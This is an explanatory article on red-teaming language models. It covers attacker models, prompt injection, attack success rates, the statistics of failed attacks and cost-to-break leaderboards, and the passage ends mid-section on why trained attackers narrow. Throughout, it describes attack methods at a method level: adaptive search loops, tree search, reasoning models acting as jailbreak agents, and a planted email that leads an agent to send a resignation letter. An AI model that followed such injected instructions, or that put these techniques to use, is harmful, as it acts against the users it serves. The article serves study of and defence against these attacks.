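# Red-team models, attack transfer and the case for diverse attackers

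## Red-team models and the attacks they write

A red-team model is a language model that writes inputs meant to make another AI model misbehave. The target model may insult a user, leak private data, give instructions for making a weapon, or obey a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. AI developers build red-team models mainly to find weaknesses in their own systems before anyone else does. Human testers did this work first and still do much of it, but they are slow and expensive, and a model can write half a million test questions.

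The term "red team" comes from the military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes US Cold War simulations of the 1960s in which a red team played the adversary and tried to compromise a system, while a blue team defended it and fixed the gaps. The practice spread to cybersecurity and airport security, and then to AI development. Unlike red teaming, ordinary evaluation scores a model's answers to a fixed set of benchmark questions. Verma and colleagues liken evaluation to running the tests a software team already has, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

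For AI developers, red teaming usually includes fixing the model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. In the paper's own project, at the AI company Anthropic, 324 US crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks by hand in conversations with the company's models of the time. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 of the workers, so even a large human team may mostly test the ideas of a fairly small group.

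### Targets, jailbreaks and judges

The target is the model or system under attack. It may be a bare language model or a product with filters, tools and access to a user's email. A jailbreak is an input that gets the target to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic noted in a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 that some jailbreaks unblock only minor bad behaviour, while others open up a wide range of harmful outputs. A jailbreak that opens up a wide range is called universal, and one that unblocks a specific behaviour is called narrow.

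Many recent attacks are prompt injections, which make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. The instructions may come from a user trying to override the developer's rules, or from an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. In the second case, the user is the victim and may never see the attack.

Somebody or something has to decide whether an attack worked. This is the judge, which can be a person, a simple program that searches for certain words, or another language model. The attack success rate is then the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the pieces formally. Take a harmful request P. The attacker turns it into a new prompt τ(P), the target L responds with L(τ(P)), and the judge J compares that response with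 the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over n requests,

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

If 65 of 100 attacks get a 1, the rate is 0.65. That number depends on the judge, the choice of requests and how many tries the attacker gets. Some researchers count every attempt separately, while others count a request as broken if any one of many attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons use rates that measure different things.

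### The red-team loop

The standard design for automated red-teaming comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022), in which one language model attacked another. The target was a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind, built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The attacker was also Gopher, under a different prompt. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people were paid to try to provoke chatbots. It predicted whether a reply was offensive.

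In this loop, the attacker writes many test cases, the target answers each one, and the classifier picks out the cases that led to a harmful answer. This only requires sending text to the target and reading its replies, so it works without access to the target's internals. The researchers also wanted test cases in normal, fluent language, because earlier automated methods often produced gibberish that made a model fail without showing much about why it failed or whether a real user would ever run into the problem.

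Perez and colleagues generated the test cases in four ways:

- Zero-shot prompting gives the attacker a short instruction and no examples, then samples many continuations. In the main experiment the instruction was just the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone.
- Few-shot prompting adds some of the earlier questions to the prompt as examples, with a preference for those that had drawn offensive replies.
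- Supervised learning goes further and fine-tunes the attacker on the questions that had worked, so that it produces more like them.
- Reinforcement learning lets the attacker write questions, rewards it more the more offensive the classifier rates the reply, and adjusts it to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Even the crudest method, zero-shot generation, found 18,444 failures. It produced half a million questions, most of them casual, and 3.7% drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning produced attackers that succeeded far more often, but their questions were less varied. The experiment's design has held up much better than its target, a 2022 chatbot that was a plain language model steered by a written prompt. These rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often current assistants fail.

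One reason is that the parts are interchangeable. Perez and colleagues looked for leaks of training data by replacing the offensiveness classifier with a check for any 13 consecutive words that also appeared in the training text, and found 1,709 replies with such a match. They looked for phone numbers by changing the attacker's prompt and using a simple pattern search to check the replies. Out of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and the chatbot sometimes gave out real helpline numbers, including one for suicide prevention, where they made no sense. They also had the attacker hold whole conversations with the target and found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

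A team can use this method to search for any failure it can describe to an attacker and recognise with a judge, but it will mostly miss other failures. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a biased attacker asks too little about some topics or groups of people, and that a poor classifier raises false alarms or, worse, misses an entire type of failure. They recommended generating hundreds of thousands of cases to offset the attacker's bias, and they presented the method as a complement to manual testing.

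### Who uses red-team models now

OpenAI has described its current practice in the most detail. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that the company trained with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and learned by attacking a group of other models while those models learned to resist. It can send a draft attack to the target, read the result, revise the draft and try again before submitting a final version.

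OpenAI uses the attacks for safety training and for measurement. While training GPT-5.6, it fed the model GPT-Red's prompt injections and rewarded it for resisting them, as it has done with earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. A strong attacker also gives some idea of how much harder each new model is to break than the last. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, in a test against the older GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. However, the scenarios were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still come up with new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

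Testing before release has become routine as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, describes new rounds of automated red teaming with the company's latest internal attackers and tests of whether earlier jailbreaks still worked. Human testers are still used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment and describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks. It also warns that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

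### What outsiders and internal teams each have in their favour

Perez and colleagues saw from the start that anyone with a language model could use their method to attack a commercial system automatically and on a large scale. Such an attacker would have at least three advantages over the developer's own red team.

The most basic advantage outsiders have is that they need only one attack to succeed, whereas the developer has to defend against all of them, and the number of possible text inputs is practically endless. Outsiders may also look for harms that nobody inside thought to test. A hate speech classifier will not detect misinformation, so a team with only that classifier could run its red-teaming loop for months without learning of the problem. Perez and colleagues suggested training classifiers on many kinds of harm and surveying possible harms broadly, which should narrow the gap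 but is unlikely to close it. Finally, attacks often transfer, so an input that works on one model may work unchanged on another. If it doesn't, the attacker can still use it as training data to produce new attacks more easily than from scratch.

The worry was reasonable, and by 2025 the method had become much easier to misuse than in 2022. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four off-the-shelf reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) a written instruction to jailbreak a target model through conversation. The attackers received no further training and no help along the way. In each conversation, an attacker had ten turns to get one of nine models widely used at the time to fulfil one of 70 harmful requests. Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance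 detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The 97% success rate in the paper's abstract means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced the maximum score. A developer of a single target would want the rate for that target, which was about 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a maximum score on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 235B on only 13%, largely because Qwen3 kept announcing its tactics to the target and sometimes confused its role with the target's. When given the requests directly, no target gave maximum-score answers to more than about 4% of them. The attackers' successes therefore depended mostly on the conversations, which a person could start without any technical skill.

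Safety training does not reliably keep a model from becoming an attacker. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes how researchers made a safety-trained model better at red teaming, including for goals that were not in its red-team training.

Internal teams also have advantages, and Perez and colleagues listed four. First, outsiders usually face rate limits, which cap how many queries they may send, while a developer can test as much as its computers allow. OpenAI reports that an automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, equivalent to about eighty years on a single chip. Second, internal teams can inspect the target's internal workings and training data, which lets them check, for example, whether a number in a reply is a real person's or an invented one. Third, they know what went into the system and where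 it is likely to be weak. Fourth, they can find and fix faults before the public uses the model, which Perez and colleagues thought was perhaps the most important advantage.

OpenAI made much the same case three years later for the agent in its web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the company can use its access to the model's internals, its knowledge of the defences and its computing power to stay ahead of outside attackers. The company's trained attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one attack it found, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the new class of attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it released to all users.

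Some of these advantages look weaker than they did in 2022. Rate limits do little against an attacker that needs only ten messages, and they do nothing to protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Perez and colleagues themselves doubted how far secrecy would protect a system, since an outsider can develop attacks on a similar model and then use them on the real one. A head start can also be short. GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that was new to OpenAI, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found it independently at about the same time.

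An internal team that runs the loop builds up a long record of attacks, most of them unsuccessful. It is unclear what that record proves about the target if an outsider needs only one success. It also matters whether the recorded attacks are varied enough if outsiders will look where nobody has tested. Old attacks help people make new ones, so someone has to decide who should see them. Ganguli and colleagues published all 38,961 of their attacks, while OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself.

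## What successful and failed attacks say about a model's robustness

One successful attack that can be repeated refutes the claim that nobody can break the model. Failed attacks can't prove that claim, however many there are, because a different kind of attack may still work on the first attempt. They only put an upper bound on how often similar attacks are likely to succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that because a test can't prove a defence is robust, testers should try as hard as possible to break it and, if they can't, report that they failed.

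For some purposes, a red team needs only one successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an existence proof, because it produces examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common the behaviour is. A test with no successful attacks can be good evidence about how often a model fails, but only for fairly common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the strength of this evidence for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. If the model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of such prompts, a run with no harmful answers shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of answering all 520 without a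 failure.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a red team sends a model 1,000 attacks and all of them fail. If the attacks are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that the upper bound is about 3/n after n failures and no successes. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

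If the true rate were at the 0.3% bound, an outsider who sent another 1,000 attacks of the same kind would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. The bound also applies only to the kind of attacks tested. As Kaur points out, a model could fail on nearly every prompt of a type that the test almost never samples and still show no failures in the test.

The attacks are rarely independent, either. Red-team models tend to write many variations on a few ideas, so the 1,000 attacks might really be 20 attack families with 50 attacks in each. An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same strategy, however they are worded. If the target recognises the strategy behind one attack, it will probably resist the other 49 as well, and those 49 failures add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a quantity called the design effect, which Kaur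 applies to red teaming:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attacks in each family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of 0 means one attack's result does not help predict the others in its family, and a correlation of 1 means all attacks in a family succeed or fail together. With 50 attacks per family and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. Dividing 1,000 by 25.5 gives an effective sample of about 39 attacks, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7.7% instead of 0.3%.

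| Attacks that all failed | Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families of 50 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 20 families of 50 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 20 families of 50 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 20 families of 50 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 15% |
| 20 families of 500 | 0.5 | 250.5 | 40 | 7.5% |
| 200 families of 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 333 | 0.9% |

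On these assumptions, writing ten times as many attacks in the same 20 families barely lowers the bound. Spreading the original 1,000 attacks over 200 families lowers it to 0.9%.

The weak point of the calculation is the correlation between attacks in the same family, which the team can't estimate when every attack fails because the results don't vary. It has to assume a value, perhaps one from an earlier run in which some attacks worked. Kaur also warns that an effective sample size is only a rough heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate. For 20 families of 50 attacks and a correlation of 0.5, such a model puts the upper bound at about 3.3%, which is less than half the 7.7% from the effective sample size but eleven times the figure for independent attacks.

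Trials are harder to count when the attacker adapts. Kaur considers a hundred messages from one expert to be a single trial if each message depends on the target's last reply. Another trial would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. Ten failed campaigns would therefore put an upper bound of about 26% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds, no matter how many messages they included.

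A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is robust if the attacker breaks weak models much more often than acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If an attacker breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the target is weak by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% of weak models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns cut those odds by less than a factor of eight. The success rate against weak models is the same in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge how strong the evidence from a failure is. A team also has to test its attacker on a model it considers acceptable, as well as on one it knows to be breakable. AI developers often have suitable models for the breakable case, but according to Kaur almost none publish the result.

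### How many faults lie behind the successes

Many successful attacks may exploit a single weakness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks succeed, 290 from one family and ten from five others. If the developer fixes the weakness that the large family exploits, the attack success rate falls from 30% to 1%, even though five of the six families still work. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that two attack methods with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, which need different defences. They also find that most published methods still rely on strategies designed by people, and that these often produce prompts with the same few patterns.

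A count of successes that discounts near-duplicates would help. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI uses one in its tests of commercial models, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The testers build every attack from a list of known techniques. They measure the overlap between any two attacks by dividing the number of techniques both use by the number at least one uses, leaving out any technique common to all the attacks. They then convert these overlaps into an effective number of distinct successes. Ten equally successful attacks count as ten if they have no techniques in common, about 1.8 if every pair overlaps by half, and one if their techniques are identical. This measures variety in how the attacks are built, which is easier to observe than variety in the faults they exploit but may not match it.

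The successes can also give an estimate of how much the team has yet to find. During the Second World War, as *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) recounts, Alan Turing wanted to break Enigma messages by checking only some of the possible words, and needed to know how likely he was to meet a word he had not yet seen. The result was the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. In red teaming, it takes this form:

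chance that the next success comes from a new family ≈ families seen exactly once / total successes

If 30 families appear exactly once among a team's 200 successes, an estimated 15% (30/200) of its next successes should come from families it has not seen. That share should fall as the team finds them. A biologist can use the same arithmetic to judge how many of a forest's species a survey has missed, and *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a form of species discovery.

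To derive the estimate, suppose that a family makes up a share p of the attacker's successes. The chance that it is absent from the first n successes and appears in the next is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 successes is n + 1 times as large, because it could appear at any of the n + 1 positions. Adding over all families, the chance of meeting a new family after n successes is the number of families we expect to see exactly once in n + 1 successes, divided by n + 1. *Forking* (2026), which uses the estimate to study language-model training, gives this identity for independent draws from one fixed distribution.

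An attacker in training doesn't meet those conditions. Its attacks change as it learns, so its early and late successes don't come from the same distribution. An attacker rewarded only for success also often settles on one family of attacks and repeats it. If all 200 successes belong to that family, no family appears exactly once and the estimate is 0/200. This attacker probably will find nothing new, as the estimate suggests, but the developer is worried about other attackers, who may start from different ideas.

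The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its attacks into families. If it counts every new wording as a separate family, the same 200 successes could give an estimate of 100%. If the sorting is sensible, a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is reassuring only if the attackers were varied.

### Averages and the strongest attack

An attack success rate is an average over the attacks the tester included, but a real adversary has no reason to keep using the ones that fail. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how far the success rate of the strongest attack family can exceed the average. Franco attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed.

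| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Tree search over many draft prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| All attempts pooled | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The pooled rates are low because about 70% of the attempts were fixed disguises, which rarely worked. Adding more fixed disguises would lower the average without making either model safer. An adversary would skip them and use the tree search, in which an attacker model writes several drafts, develops the ones that come closest to working and drops the rest.

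The mix of attacks can also change the ranking of models. Franco later tested the newer Fable 5.1 with two of the four attack families. Tree search succeeded on 8.8% of requests, about the same as for Opus 4.8, but persuasion succeeded on 7.6%, more than twice the rate for Opus 4.8 and eighteen times the rate for Fable 5. A test using only tree search would have rated Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 as roughly equally robust. Some of the difference may come from the newer attacker model Franco used in the later round.

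Attackers can also succeed through persistence, even when each try is unlikely to work. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also tested a small Llama 2 model, now several generations old, by making each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times without a jailbreak, with the model set to give more random answers. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

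### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker designs attacks for the particular defence under test and changes them when they fail. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared the two approaches on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

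The team used existing kinds of attack. Its automated attacks all ran the same loop: propose candidate prompts, score how close each one comes to succeeding, keep the best, and use them to write the next batch. One version trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, another had a language model mutate the best prompts over many generations, and a third used the target's internals to calculate which changes would help. The team picked whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence and set no tight limit on computing power. It also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

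Quite different kinds of defence failed similarly against adaptive attacks. Two of them add instructions or markings to help the model keep to the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence trains the model on examples of known attacks, and the success rate against it rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Of four filters that scan text for signs of an attack, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

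These figures are not estimates for today's commercial systems. The defences came from research papers, a filter vendor and other developers, and the team mostly tested them one at a time, whereas the best-defended products now combine several. The attackers also had information that an outsider may lack, such as how confident a filter was in each verdict. The results are much stronger evidence that the original tests were inadequate. Designers had often built their defences against known attacks and then tested them on similar ones, so a near-zero attack success rate showed little more than that a defence could stop the kinds of attack it was built for.

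### Cost to break

If enough effort will break any model, a tester can measure how much effort it takes. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures it in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate. They then combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. Both sets covered 23 core strategies about equally.

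The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, defined here as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they tested in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area, and it had to succeed on half to advance. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, then ran those that passed on the full set of 72 per area.

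| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The costs of $58 and $278 are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, screens each candidate cheaply, and pays for a full test of those that pass. This attacker's cost is roughly the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of candidates the attacker must work through and the number of attempts spent on each. They count near-duplicates as fewer successes, which makes the modelled search longer. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the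 four areas where either had a universal jailbreak. Random search found no universal jailbreak for either in biology, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, is misleading where it describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested.

The expert's 385 successful attacks on Grok 4.5 don't represent 385 separate weaknesses. Random and expert attacks had closely related success rates across the combinations of model and area for Grok and Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was mostly more effective at exploiting weaknesses that random search had already found.

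The leaderboard's clean results should be interpreted more cautiously than its bad ones. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, and the announcement describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a cybersecurity jailbreak had led the US government to restrict Fable 5 for part of June. Franco's tree search also got harmful answers from the model on 5% of requests. That result is consistent with the leaderboard because Franco counted single successes over a much broader range of harms, while a universal jailbreak has to work repeatedly in one of the most heavily guarded areas.

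The $14,000 figure also relies on the rule of three, which assumes that the attacks are independent. But they all draw on the same 67 techniques, and if attacks with the same core strategy tend to fail together, the evidence supports a lower minimum cost. The judge adds further doubt, because it missed 24% of the real successes in a sample that people checked by hand. All the real successes in the sample were against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample also included answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none was a real success, so the judge's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown.

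Dollar costs depend on the attacker's tools, and these estimates assume FAR.AI's. Robustness can also be measured by how long a skilled person takes to break a model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed to break some models rose from about ten minutes to about seven hours within six months, though the testers eventually broke every system. In July 2026 FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but only hours to break models with downloadable weights, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, which accompanies an interview with him. Safeguards at the best-defended companies seem to have become much harder to break, though none has proved unbreakable.

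The effort needed also varies between harmful tasks, and an average doesn't show this. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows survival curves from medicine, where they show the share of patients still alive after each year. Here, the curve shows the share of tasks that the target has still resisted after one strategy, two strategies and so on. If the first strategy breaks 20 of 100 tasks and the second breaks 10 of the remaining 80, the curve is at 70%. Tasks that survive to the end count as unbroken so far, since the next strategy might have worked. The curve is useful for planning because it shows whether further effort is still finding failures, but it depends on which strategies the team has and the order in which it tries them.

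### The case for fixed test sets

Fixed test sets are still useful because they cost little to run, anyone can rerun them, and every model gets the same questions. An adaptive attacker works differently against each target, so it can be hard to tell whether one model did better because it was stronger or because the attacker happened to perform worse. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a benchmark for this purpose. It grades a system on ordinary safety tests, then applies widely known jailbreaks and reports how far the grade drops. MLCommons, an industry group, intends companies to repeat the test as part of their normal operations.

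Rerunning the same attacks can show that a new version of a model has lost protection the old one had. When Timm and colleagues ran a fixed set on Grok 4.3 and its successor Grok 4.5, the ten universal jailbreaks that the expert had found in biology no longer worked, but in each of the other four areas the number of universal jailbreaks was about the same or higher. Without a fixed set, xAI's customers could not easily have told whether the improvement was general or limited to biology. A bad score is also informative in itself. If a model falls to public techniques that its competitors already block, its developer needs to improve its defenses, regardless of the statistics of rare failures.

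A fair comparison requires the same attacks, the same number of tries against each model, and a judge that makes the same kinds of mistake on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, it reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%, respectively.

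The set also has to be large, and developers must not have trained on it. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which gives about a 23% chance of detecting that fall, and HarmBench, another common set, has 400, which gives about a 19% chance.

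## Why attackers trained to succeed repeat themselves

A red-team model trained only to succeed tends to find a few attacks that work and then write versions of them over and over. Researchers call this narrowing, or mode collapse. It is easy to overlook because the attack success rate keeps rising while the attacks grow more alike. Even thousands of such attacks provide little evidence about other weaknesses.

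The first experiments with trained attackers, in 2022, found that the attackers repeated themselves. Several studies in 2026 measured this repetition in attackers trained with newer methods and looked for its cause. Their results depend a good deal on how they measured variety.

### How to measure variety

Self-BLEU measures how much a set of texts repeats the same wording. It builds on BLEU, a machine translation score that compares a text with reference texts by counting the short word sequences they share. Researchers calculate Self-BLEU by scoring each text against the others in the set and averaging the results. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) explains that identical texts score 1 and completely different texts score 0, so a lower score means more varied wording.

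Cosine distance is meant to compare meanings. An encoder model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For two embeddings u and v,

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distance over all pairs gives the spread of the set. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes Self-BLEU and cosine distance as popular measures for trained attackers, but warns that widely spread embeddings don't guarantee varied attack styles.

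A third option is to sort the attacks into families and calculate the entropy of the family labels. If family k makes up a share pₖ of the attacks and there are K families,

normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

This is 0 if every attack belongs to one family and 1 if all families have equal shares.

Word overlap and embeddings can both rate paraphrases of a single strategy as varied. Suppose a child tries three arguments for a snack:

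- Grandma said I can have a biscuit before dinner.
- My teacher told us to eat cookies this afternoon.
- I tidied my room, so I can have a biscuit before dinner.

The sentences about Grandma and the teacher use the same strategy, claiming an adult's permission, but have no words in common. The Grandma sentence shares six of its eight word pairs with the sentence about the tidy room, which uses a different strategy. Any measure of word overlap would therefore rate the Grandma sentence as more similar to the tidy room sentence than to the teacher sentence.

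An encoder would represent biscuits and cookies similarly, but its output also reflects the setting, which has nothing to do with the strategy. Suppose an encoder outputs only four numbers, for claiming permission, claiming a reward, being at home and being at school, and the setting counts twice as much as the strategy. The Grandma sentence becomes (1, 0, 2, 0), the teacher sentence (1, 0, 0, 2) and the tidy-room sentence (0, 1, 2, 0). The cosine distance is 0.8 between the two claims of permission, but only 0.2 between the Grandma and tidy-room sentences.

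Real measures have the same flaw. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people with engineering degrees whether pairs of correct solutions to a maths problem used the same approach. The researchers then lightly reworded solutions, for instance by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. This pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches, on both word-pair distance and cosine distance. They also examined a training method that rewards varied wording, and found that 80.6% of its gain in textual variety came from differences between solutions with the same approach. In the smaller of two models trained this way, the average number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.3 to 1.5.

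Strategy labels avoid this problem if the labels are good, but people don't always agree on them. The annotators in the maths experiment agreed on 80% of pairs, and attack strategies are probably harder to tell apart.

### The 2022 attacker and the word "invisible"

In their 2022 experiments on DeepMind's chatbot, Perez and colleagues found that variety fell as success rose. They measured variety by comparing each question with 1,000 others from the same source, using Self-BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, and by counting how many three-word sequences were unique.

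| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a short instruction only | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Attacker with earlier questions as examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on questions that worked | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
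| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The most successful attacker trained with reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for an attacker given only a short instruction. But 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so training led the attacker to keep asking that.

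With a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, the attacker roughly matched the human adversaries in success and variety. Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the success rate but made the attacks more alike, raising Self-BLEU from 52 to 79. A team that chose its settings by success rate alone would have picked this more repetitive attacker, which asked about invisibility.

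Counting words was enough to find the problem here because the attacker repeated a single word, but later attackers have narrowed their range of attacks while still varying their wording.

### How a reward for success narrows the attacker

The attackers in the 2026 experiments learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same harmful request, perhaps 16 of them. The target answers each one, and in the simplest version the judge gives a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Each attack then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the average for the group:

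advantage of attack i = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the successful attacks more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely.

The formula does not measure how similar the attacks are, so four successes with the same trick earn as much reward as four with different tricks. If all 16 attacks are copies of one that works, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so training does nothing to bring back variety.

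A simplified model gives an idea of how small differences add up. Suppose the attacker knows two attack families, A and B, and that each update multiplies a family's share by the exponential of its success rate s, after which the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. After t updates,

share of A / share of B = starting ratio × e^((s_A − s_B) × t)

If family A succeeds 30% of the time and family B 20%, and they start with equal shares, the ratio of A's share to B's after 24 updates is e^2.4, or about 11 to 1.

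| Updates | Share of family A | Share of family B | Overall success rate | Groups of 16 with a success from family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25.0% | 81% |
| 12 | 77% | 23% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 24 | 92% | 8% | 29.2% | 24% |
| 48 | 99% | 1% | 29.9% | 3% |

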